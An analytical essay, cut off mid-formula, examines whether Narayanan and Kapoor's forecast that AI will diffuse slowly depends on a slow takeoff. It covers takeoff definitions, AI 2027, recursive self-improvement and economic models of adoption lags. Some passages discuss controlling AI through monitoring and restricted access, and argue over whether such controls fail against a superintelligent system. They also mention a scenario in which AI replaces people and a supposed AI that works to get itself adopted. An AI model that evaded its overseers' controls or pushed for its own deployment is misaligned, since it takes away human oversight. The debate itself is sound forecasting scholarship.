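# Does the claim that AI will spread slowly depend on a slow takeoff?

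## The slow-diffusion claim and the meaning of takeoff speed

The normal-technology thesis is the view that artificial intelligence will change societies profoundly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with institutions and habits setting the pace. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, put it forward in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. They argue that a new AI method changes little by itself. Firms have to build products with it, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations and laws have to adjust. Each of these steps takes time, however good the method is.

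Many other writers expect faster change through a *takeoff*, a period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps because the systems take over the research that improves them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoffs, but they also hold that their forecast of slow change would hold even if AI progressed rapidly. This second position is the independence claim. Critics suspect that the forecast convinces only readers who have already ruled out a fast takeoff. Whether the critics are right depends on what "takeoff" and "independent" mean, and people use both words in several ways.

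### The essay and its rival

Narayanan and Kapoor mean "normal" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. They predict what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. By "normal" they don't mean "minor". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published that September to clear up misreadings, they say that plain "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

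Two weeks before the essay, a group that included the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander released AI 2027, a scenario that became the standard statement of the opposing view. The timing was a coincidence, since the Institute's symposium on AI and democracy had set the essay's date. In the summary given by *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (2025), the best model is a superhuman programmer working at thirty times human speed by March 2027. AI systems then take over their own engineering, superintelligence follows, and the United States and China race for it. Both countries set up special economic zones with fewer obstacles to adoption. The scenario ends with people either living alongside far more capable AI systems or being replaced by them.

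So the two forecasts disagree about adoption as well as invention. In AI 2027, governments remove the obstacles to adoption because the potential gains are so large. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the obstacles to remain, and think some of them should. When Lifland and Kapoor debated in May 2025, Lifland said that Kapoor's future was plausible but that his own was much more likely.

### Four stages, from a language model to the economy

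Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI changes society into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, and *innovation* is the development of products that use them. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use such a product. *Diffusion* is the change in working processes, organisations, laws and norms that makes using it worthwhile. The word "diffusion" can also mean the spread of a technology through an economy, and "slow diffusion" nearly always has this wider sense. Each stage has what they call a speed limit, which faster progress at another stage does not raise.

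Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk follow one example from start to finish. The invention is the large language model, a system that learns to produce text, including computer code, from large amounts of existing text. Researchers track progress on these models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Narayanan names herding as the limit on the speed of this progress, meaning that researchers crowd around the same few ideas.

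The innovation is the AI code editor, in which a model writes and edits the user's code. It is limited by the gap between the model's capability and its reliability. A model that writes a working function nine times in ten does well on a benchmark but is tiresome in an editor, because the user has to find the one that fails. The right measure at this stage is therefore the uplift study, which compares people's work with and without the tool.

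Adoption happens when individuals start using the editor to make simple apps. They have to learn what to ask for and when to distrust the result, and safety worries hold some of them back. Surveys are the way to track adoption.

Narayanan's example of the last stage is "extreme personalization". This might mean software written for a single clinic or household instead of packages sold to millions. It would require new ways of selling and maintaining software, and new rules about who is responsible when it fails. Only economic indicators would show that this stage had happened. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that users' habits change slowly but predictably, while institutional reform needs collective action and may not happen at all. That makes this stage the hardest to forecast. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone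 can see the harm the delay causes.

The intuition behind the independence claim is that a better language model does not change, for example, air traffic control's procurement rules. But the later of the four stages can also affect the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI developers have used up what models can learn from the internet and that models must now "learn by doing", so slow adoption also holds back innovation. *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis in Steve Newman's newsletter Second Thoughts, concludes that each advance in AI therefore has to wait until people have widely deployed the one before it. If that is right, capabilities and diffusion are connected, and slow diffusion slows takeoff.

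### What takeoff speed measures

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI capability takes to rise from roughly human intellect to something far above it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts some years before AI 2027, observed that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

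In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, roughly the present rate, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the fastest growth the world economy has known. Kokotajlo checked historical estimates of world output for precedents of a "fast" takeoff, in the same relative sense. He found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one in the millennia before that, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse.

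On this economic measure, slow diffusion rules out a fast takeoff by definition, so we learn nothing about AI from that fact. If AI's effects reach output over decades, output cannot suddenly double in a year, whatever the laboratories have built. Even a superintelligent system would not count as a takeoff if no firm had found a use for it.

The measure also misleads in the other direction, when adoption is late and then sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary part grows 3 percent a year while the AI-driven part quadruples every year from a tiny base. For a long time, AI barely affects total output. At the start of the first year in which output doubles, the AI-driven part is still only about half the size of the rest, and total output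 has risen by about two thirds over the preceding four years. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is fast, even though the AI-driven part grew at a steady rate throughout.

Christiano expected growth figures to show a warning before very powerful AI arrived. He reasoned that somebody would build a slightly worse version first, and that this version would already transform the world. This assumes quick adoption. If firms need ten years to absorb the worse version and the better one arrives in two, output will not rise in time to provide the warning. The economic definition of takeoff speed therefore includes an assumption about diffusion, which makes it useless for asking whether diffusion depends on takeoff.

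Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy measures takeoff by capability. It estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts once AI is able to do it, even if no employer uses AI for it. Scott Alexander's summary, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Davidson's estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. On Bostrom's scale that is a moderate takeoff. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but very steep.

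From here on, takeoff speed means how fast AI capabilities rise. A three-year takeoff could then be followed by a thirty-year diffusion without contradiction, and whether that would happen is an empirical question. People who expect very fast progress accept the distinction too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI's progress as a "very fast exponential". *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that at a summit in India in February 2026 he separated what a technology can do from the time its capabilities take to "diffuse into the world", and attributed the lag to operational friction, regulatory uncertainty and institutional inertia. The disagreement is over whether such lags would last once AI systems became much more capable.

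### Three senses of independence

Narayanan and Kapoor state the independence claim most plainly in their guide. They predict slow timelines because impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) later used slightly softer wording in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They wrote that human and organisational change will hold back the transformation of society "more than" progress in capabilities will, which leaves capabilities some influence.

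The claim that slow diffusion doesn't depend on a slow takeoff might be a *logical* one, meaning that no premise in the argument for slow diffusion mentions the pace of capability gains. The four stages seem to meet this condition, since air traffic control and learning curves are facts about people. But in the guide Narayanan and Kapoor also list, among the basic premises behind both their economic and their safety conclusions, that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. This premise is about how high capabilities can go rather than how fast they get there, though a low ceiling would shorten any takeoff. Newman, who showed Narayanan and Kapoor a draft and corrected several errors they pointed out, still concluded that their slow timeline rests mostly on a choice to keep people in charge of AI systems and a prediction that no fast path exists to AI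 general and intelligent enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies. If Newman is right, logical independence fails, because that prediction is a premise about takeoff.

*Causal* independence is a stronger, counterfactual claim. It holds if, for example, the adoption lag in medicine would be just as long after a three-year takeoff as after a thirty-year one. An argument that passes the logical test can still fail this one. A clerk in 1830 could use the speed of horses and the state of the roads to estimate how long a letter would take to cross England. His estimate assumed nothing about steam engines, but the railways still made it wrong.

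AI that does the work of adoption itself might play the part of the railway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes the argument for rapid diffusion, which is that highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment bottlenecks. Newman adds that competition could speed adoption, since startups or lightly regulated countries might adopt first and displace more cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. That seems right for statutes and licensing boards, but it is less obviously right for learning curves, which a more capable system might shorten by being easier to work with. Fast progress could also lengthen some lags. Narayanan and Kapoor point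 out that people now have to decide about each new capability as soon as it exists, and faster progress would mean more such decisions.

*Evidential* independence matters most to someone adding up reasons to expect gradual change. A policymaker might be 70 percent confident that takeoff will be slow and 70 percent confident that diffusion will be slow, and think that abrupt upheaval requires both expectations to fail. If the two are unrelated, the chance of upheaval is 0.3 times 0.3, or 9 percent. But if she thinks a fast takeoff would have an 80 percent chance of removing the barriers to adoption, the chance of upheaval is 0.3 times 0.8, or 24 percent. She can still be 70 percent confident in slow diffusion overall, because the barriers nearly always hold if takeoff is slow. She needs to estimate the chance of slow diffusion *given* a fast takeoff, and data on how firms adopt today's AI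 are only indirect evidence of it.

Reasons for optimism about AI do overlap in this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists several separately: that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists, that developers will build safety controls step by step, and that physical and infrastructural constraints prevent a fast takeover. All three rely on the expectation that nothing sudden will happen, so a sudden jump would weaken them all. Slow diffusion belongs with them if a fast takeoff would undo it. It would also overlap with slow takeoff if Narayanan is right that AI must learn by doing, because delays in adoption would then help cause the slow takeoff.

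It also matters which changes the policymaker hopes will be gradual. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan base their forecast about jobs on the speed of diffusion, but their case about deliberate misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders. They note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. So slow diffusion could be a sound second reason to expect gradual change in employment while giving no reason to expect it in cyberattacks.

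## What Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and what they concede about self-improving AI

The claim that AI will spread slowly depends on a slow takeoff to the extent that the reasons for it are themselves claims about takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor never numbered their reasons. They presented their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as the statement of a worldview and left the point-by-point defence for later, so readers have to piece the argument together from the essay's examples and the pair's later writing.

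### The argument in eight premises

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with what they call highly consequential tasks, in which mistakes can do serious harm. For an earlier paper, they had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior and inform decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant is likely to reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems used regression, a decades-old statistical technique. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because testers cannot foresee every situation in which a complicated model will have to work. A sepsis detection tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in such tasks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project,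 the group behind AI 2027, quotes these findings and dismisses them as a relic of the 2010s, when such predictors were almost the only AI that seemed useful.

Put together with the later texts, the essay yields eight premises:

1. AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, and not while it is still in development. This leaves takeoff open.
2. Products, users, organisations and laws each need time to adjust to a new method, and faster research does not shorten that time. This leaves takeoff open.
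3. Regulators, professions and firms hold AI back where errors are costly, and they are right to do so. This leaves takeoff open.
4. Better AI cannot remove these delays, because their causes lie outside AI systems. This allows a fast takeoff but limits what one could achieve.
5. In costly tasks that nobody can simulate, AI becomes good enough for use only by learning from use. This limits takeoff, because ability at these tasks can then grow no faster than deployment.
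6. AI research has brakes of its own, and AI systems will take it over gradually. This limits the speed of takeoff.
7. In most real tasks, AI acting alone cannot far surpass trained people who have good tools, AI among them. This limits how far a takeoff can go.
8. People can keep AI systems under control by restricting and monitoring them, even if the systems' aims are faulty. This leaves the speed of takeoff open but assumes that the systems stay within reach of their overseers.

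Someone who expects AI to overtake humanity next year could accept what Narayanan and Kapoor say about deployment, adjustment and regulation, but would have to reject what they say about learning from use, AI research and human ability.

### Speeding up methods and rejecting fast takeoffs

In a passage on AI research that the AI Futures Project also quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor give their strongest statement that slow impact does not depend on slow progress in AI. They write that their argument for slow impact is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They reason that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts".

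Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI researchers slow their own field because they have always crowded around popular ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they have spent most of the last decade on a single design, the transformer, despite its well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI may one day improve its own methods and speed up progress in them without limit, but they think a gradual increase in the automation of research is more likely than a sudden arrival of self-improvement.

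In the essay's introduction, however, Narayanan and Kapoor "reject 'fast takeoff' scenarios" and therefore see no need to describe any world beyond the one in the essay's second part, where AI is far more advanced than today and people still control it. They also call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

These passages are consistent. A doctor can believe that her patient doesn't smoke and that she would prescribe the same drug if he did. But she has to be right that the drug would work for a smoker, and details in the essay make the corresponding claim about AI doubtful.

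The passage refers to "methods", which belong to the invention stage of the four-stage scheme, so it covers only faster invention. Takeoff is a broader idea that includes the ability to do a nurse's or an engineer's job dependably. Narayanan and Kapoor think this ability comes from a feedback loop between innovation and diffusion, in which people use a product, it fails in some ways, and its makers improve it. Faster progress in methods would not speed up the part of the loop that happens in workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that methods may improve at any speed while denying that this alone would produce a takeoff in the full sense.

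The forecast's limited horizon is another difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but not about electricity or computers, and they say they don't know what comes after their own scenario. The AI Futures Project guesses from this comparison that they expect the next stage to be 50 to 100 years away, but stresses that this is only a guess. A forecast that diffusion will take, for instance, thirty years makes sense only if the next stage is at least that far away. If that stage arrived within five years, most of the diffusion would fall in a period they claim to know nothing about.

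Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between gradual automation and a discontinuous moment does not rule out a fast takeoff either. The AI Futures Project replies that its model contains no discontinuities, only continuous, extremely fast growth. To rule out that kind of takeoff, Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason why the rate of progress could not keep rising.

### Learning from use

The feedback loop might be such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor explain it by comparing AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other games, learned within hours to beat any human by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules and a great deal of computing power. Self-driving cars improve in a similar cycle. Better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, which gives engineers better data for improving the software. But that cycle took more than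 two decades, because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the last.

Suppose each round takes two years and regulators let a company drive ten times as many miles in each round as in the last. A company that starts with a thousand miles and needs a billion must go through six rounds, which takes twelve years. Faster computers would not shorten this. A system that learned better and needed only a million miles would still take three rounds, or six years.

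The critics focus on the number of miles. The AI Futures Project notes that human teenagers learn to drive in months of occasional lessons, and that the quickest need no more than twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, the decades-long loop reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and that inefficiency need not last. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan a related question: what would happen if more capable models could carry over skills from fields where data is easy to collect? Narayanan had already granted that engineers would not always have to write rules by hand for unusual cases. He held that the learning would still often have to take place inside real organisations doing real tasks, and that this limits how fast AI can progress.

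Cotra's question seems to me harder to answer, since I would expect a takeoff to improve transfer between fields. The comparison with teenagers is weaker. A sixteen-year-old has had sixteen years of seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Companies also test cars on real roads to prove that they are safe, as well as to train them. Fatal crashes are rare, so a company needs an enormous number of miles to show that its cars cause fewer of them than human drivers do, however quickly the software learned. That delay depends on regulators and the public insisting on proof, and a more capable system does not by itself make them stop.

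The AI Futures Project doubts that people will insist. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and within days millions of people were again asking it factual questions. Doctors type treatment plans into ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The group concludes that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI is adopted. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most use in high-risk professions is mundane, such as transcribing a doctor's dictated notes. They add that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation overlap to prevent irresponsible use.

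That is a good answer for hospitals, but the AI 2027 scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and can use their own models at once. If a system can learn to do AI research by practising inside a laboratory, the feedback loop does not slow that research much. Narayanan and Kapoor then have to rely on the view that even a successful takeoff in AI research would not shorten the delays outside the laboratory.

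### External bottlenecks and a footnote

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could have been more explicit, and explain that their conclusion does not depend on whether AI can improve itself. They do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to "building and deploying" powerful AI lie outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They also think that the AI community is "nowhere close" to self-improvement, and say that they have since found more unsolved research problems than they had realised. Their argument about external bottlenecks is meant to hold even if that second judgement is wrong.

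The phrase "building and deploying" covers two obstacles. Building a system that works well in law or medicine may require data from real law firms and hospitals, which is the feedback loop again, and a system that learned more from less data would need fewer firms and hospitals. Deploying it requires permission, trust and changes in how people work. On deployment, the guide offers arguments that don't depend on the limits of AI. Earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that AI can now do, so further savings there bring little, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the slow steps slow. In legal services, if one side's lawyers use AI to produce twice as many arguments, the other side's do the same, and the client is no better off, even if both sides have more capable AI.

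Self-improvement could also matter outside technical design, because a better system can do some of the work of removing bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers, to help them use its models for things like advice on spraying pesticide. A system as able as those engineers could do much of this for thousands of customers at once. The AI Futures Project goes further and expects a superintelligent system to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Pointing to external bottlenecks answers the claim that a better model will automatically be widely used, but it is a much weaker reply to the claim that a better model will work day and night to get itself used.

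In a footnote to this part of the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. They thereby concede that slow diffusion depends evidentially on whether RSI is achieved, since otherwise achieving it would not change the chance that they are wrong.

The admission also qualifies their advice that a breakthrough shouldn't change anyone's mind about the thesis. Suppose a reader puts the chance of recursive self-improvement at 25 percent, and thinks the thesis has a 50 percent chance of being wrong if it happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance that the thesis is wrong is 20 percent (0.25 times 0.5, plus 0.75 times 0.1). If a research result then convinces her that self-improvement is 40 percent likely, that chance rises to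 26 percent (0.4 times 0.5, plus 0.6 times 0.1). These numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts the footnote should grow a little more sceptical of the thesis whenever news makes self-improvement more likely. The advice still holds for other breakthroughs, such as a chatbot that writes better prose.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how much more likely they are to be wrong. The size of the increase matters, because a rise from 10 to 12 percent would leave the independence claim nearly intact. Elsewhere in the guide, they write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be broadly wrong than slightly wrong, because their worldview is tightly connected. This suggests they have in mind a larger error than diffusion taking fifteen years instead of the thirty they expected.

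### What the two sides agreed about strong AGI

In November 2025, two months after the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the AI 2027 authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought the group together and written the first draft. The group defines "strong AGI", a demanding version of artificial general intelligence, as something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems would learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people, and could do virtually everything that people do, faster and more cheaply.

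All five agree that things would not be normal at all if strong AGI were "developed and deployed in the next decade", and that in that world the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This condition requires deployment as well as development, so they do not concede that a laboratory breakthrough alone would refute the thesis, though critics could easily read it that way. If "deployed" meant "in use throughout the economy", the concession would be trivial, since rapid diffusion obviously refutes a forecast of slow diffusion.

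Narayanan and Kapoor accept the sentence because they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They think that nobody will develop it in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger, because it requires a feedback loop with the real world that limits the pace of progress. On their view, if strong AGI exists by 2035, that loop either ran fast or was not needed. So they concede that the thesis fails if the premise about learning from use fails, and that premise implies a limit on the speed of takeoff. The statement does not settle the case that would best test the independence claim, in which strong AGI exists inside a company and almost nobody outside has adopted it.

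By contrast, they say that a more gradual route to strong AGI might leave their framework useful. Both routes end at strong AGI but take different amounts of time, so it is hard to maintain that the pace of capability gains makes no difference to the thesis. The ten-year limit, however, concerns when AI reaches the level of the best people, not how fast it improves afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, *AGI is not a milestone*, had argued that reaching AGI would not be a discontinuity in AI's properties or effects and would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. The two positions are compatible because the essay was about companies declaring that they had passed some threshold, and strong AGI demands far more than those thresholds do.

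Three AI 2027 authors also concede that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, though they add in a footnote that it might stop being one somewhat earlier. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Until then, they agree, industries will hand over tasks gradually, and when AI takes over one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. Both camps predict slow diffusion for the AI of the next few years, and all five people expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025. We therefore can't tell from slow adoption of today's systems which camp is right about what follows.

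In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI systems. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so a fast takeoff would falsify it even if no employer used the resulting systems.

### The 2026 restatements

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" a future discontinuity, such as through recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from past ones. The guide had presented the same framework as true even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor list the keynote beside the original essay among the foundational essays on the AI as Normal Technology newsletter's index, so the remark was not a slip in an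 informal talk.

The condition is a weak test, though, because Narayanan describes the discontinuity by its effects. Saying that the framework holds until AI's effects stop resembling those of earlier technologies is close to a tautology. His position has content because he also argues that self-improvement by itself would not bring such a break. He separates four things that AI researchers tend to run together, and argues that none of them implies any of the others: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can do most economically valuable work, and superintelligence.

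Narayanan uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a range of things. At one end, a language model suggests many small changes to its own design or training data, a program tests them all, and the company keeps those that work. He calls this glorified hyperparameter search, after the long-established practice of letting a computer tune a model's settings. At the other end, AI would have to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas go into AI systems. He expects near-term self-improvement to do well on qualities a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. Creativity is much harder because nobody has a clear test for it, and he thinks current models lack people's ability to rework their understanding of a problem while thinking about it. He presents these as hypotheses that still need testing.

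Self-improvement went from "nowhere close" in the guide to "achievable in the lab" in the keynote, but the kind Narayanan thinks achievable is much more modest than the kind Alexander had in mind. In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the AI company Anthropic. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Narayanan expected AI to speed up AI research on well-specified tasks, so the finding is fairly consistent with the keynote but counts somewhat against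 the guide's "nowhere close".

Narayanan's case on jobs became firmer at the same time. He argued that current AI can already do much economically valuable work and that the barriers to using it are "downstream", so no laboratory milestone could put everyone out of work. Even without better models, he argued, those barriers would gradually fall over a couple of decades. This version of the economic argument requires only that organisations, laws and people adapt slowly to whatever AI can do, not that AI must learn from use before it can be good at a job.

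Narayanan's position on control moved the other way. In September 2026, commenting on Anthropic's figures for how much of its own research AI leads, he listed a sequence of steps that people confuse with one another: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, faster progress, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Even if AI did every task that anyone could specify, he expected people to remain necessary for the hard-to-define work between the tasks. He calls this human bottleneck a good thing because it gives people enough points of contact to stay in control. But he says the balance "can break" under "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop with no such points, and he proposes it as a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. A year earlier, he and Kapoor did not discuss self-improvement much because none of their conclusions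 depended on it.

### Whether the economic conclusion needs less than the safety conclusion

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments don't overlap much once a reader accepts a few basic premises, so a reader can coherently accept the first and doubt the second. The economic argument is that more capable AI won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is mainly that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems aims that match human values. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts about half of their case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he finds that average economic growth and low unemployment fit their thesis, then asks what follows if it is wrong and AI begins to improve itself. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this split as a common reaction in their reply, *Do AI Risks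 Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

The safety conclusion depends heavily on premises about takeoff. Auditing a system, monitoring it and giving it only the access it needs are sensible ways to control software that is roughly as capable as its overseers. The AI Futures Project agrees that these measures are valuable at that level, but compares relying on them against a superintelligent opponent to relying on a good password against a national intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor can reject this comparison only if AI acting alone never becomes far more capable than people assisted by AI. Speed also matters, because overseers need time to understand each system before the next replaces it.

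In the joint statement, all five authors agree that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. However, a secret gain inside a company happens during development, and the first premise of the normal-technology argument is that risk comes from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the danger lies in what the company later does with the system. But they would still have to admit that the speed of development affects how well anyone can prepare.

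The economic conclusion does not depend on the claim that AI will not far surpass people. If people with AI tools keep pace with AI acting alone, as Narayanan hopes, both might still become vastly more capable within a few years, and firms would still have to reorganise to use that capability. Even if the claim is true, AI could still overcome barriers to adoption if they were weak. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. That does not rule out AI speeding up approvals, because a regulator who approves a useful product more quickly after reading an excellent application prepared by AI is not acting against her own interest.

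The economic conclusion depends on the premise that better AI does not remove the outside delays, and that premise is stronger for some delays than for others. Narayanan's keynote names four barriers. One is reliability, which he and his colleagues measured in models released over about two years. Accuracy shot up, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability is a property of the AI systems themselves, however, and nothing in the argument shows that this barrier would remain in a fast takeoff. Another is connecting AI to the software that organisations already use, which is largely programming, the work at which AI has improved most. The third is the tacit knowledge of lawyers and doctors, which is harder to obtain because practitioners have to share it, though an AI that learned faster would need less of it. The fourth, regulation, depends least on what AI can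 do, because someone has to change the law. Narayanan also counts the reorganisation of work, which took 40 years in the case of electric factories and which no laboratory can complete. He estimates that all of these together will take a couple of decades. The economic conclusion would survive a fast takeoff nearly whole if most of that time is for changing laws and reorganising work, but not if most of it is for reliability and integration.

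## Economic models of adoption lags and automated research

Suppose that an AI system able to do most of the work in some industry already exists, and that the industry would need 20 years to absorb it at the usual pace. Narayanan's estimate for today's AI, a couple of decades, is about the same. Some of the 20 years goes on work that a capable AI system could do itself, such as building products, connecting them to a firm's old software and preparing applications for approval. Call this share of the time p, and suppose that AI does the work s times as fast as people do. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes on things that AI cannot hurry, such as waiting for a legislature to vote. The new adoption lag, in years, is

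20 × ((1 − p) + p/s)

If s is 10 and p is 0.6, twelve years of work shrink to 1.2 and the other eight years stay as they are, so the lag falls from 20 years to 9.2. With the same s, the lag falls to 2.9 years if p is 0.95, but only to 18.2 years if p is 0.1. Raising s further soon makes little difference. With p at 0.6, even an infinitely fast AI system would leave a lag of eight years.

In the formula, causal independence is the claim that p is near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change can hold with a somewhat higher p. With p at 0.3, the lag is 14.6 years, which most people would still call slow, although the takeoff has cut more than five years from it. Nobody has measured p. The history of technology shows how long earlier lags lasted, but earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption by, for example, filling in application forms.

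The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but they often overlap. If connecting the software takes 12 years, changing the licensing law takes 20, and both start on the same day, AI that does the software work ten times as fast does not shorten the lag. Fast progress might also lengthen the human part by giving people more decisions to make. If the eight human years in the first example grew to ten, the lag would be 11.2 years. Both complications support Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but competition between firms might weaken it by shortening the human part.

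Uncertainty about p matters to anyone who, like the policymaker with two reasons for calm, multiplies the chances that each will fail. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 0.3 and the chance of fast diffusion at 0.2, and thinks an abrupt impact needs both. Multiplying gives 0.06. But if fast diffusion has a probability of 0.6 given a fast takeoff, the same two figures are consistent with an answer of 0.18. The other 0.02 of her 0.2 comes from futures with a slow takeoff, in which fast diffusion has a chance of just under 3 percent. Her mistake was to count slow takeoff twice, because it is also the main reason she expects slow diffusion.

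A figure like 0.6 might come from the lag formula. If diffusion counts as fast when the lag is under ten years, then with s at 10, p must be above roughly 0.56. A forecaster who is 60 percent sure that p would be that high after a fast takeoff should use 0.6. One who is only 20 percent sure gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, the same result as before, so the simple multiplication caused no error in her case.

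### Weak links in the economy

Even if every firm adopted AI on the day it appeared, output might not rise much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links. A hospital with free and instant diagnoses, for instance, can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's essay, points out that someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted that most workers would be obsolete by now, yet the American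 economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the whole economy on this idea. Its central parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so a single scarce task limits output even if the economy has infinite amounts of all the others. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *a* of GDP, output rises by a factor of [1/(1 − *a*)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

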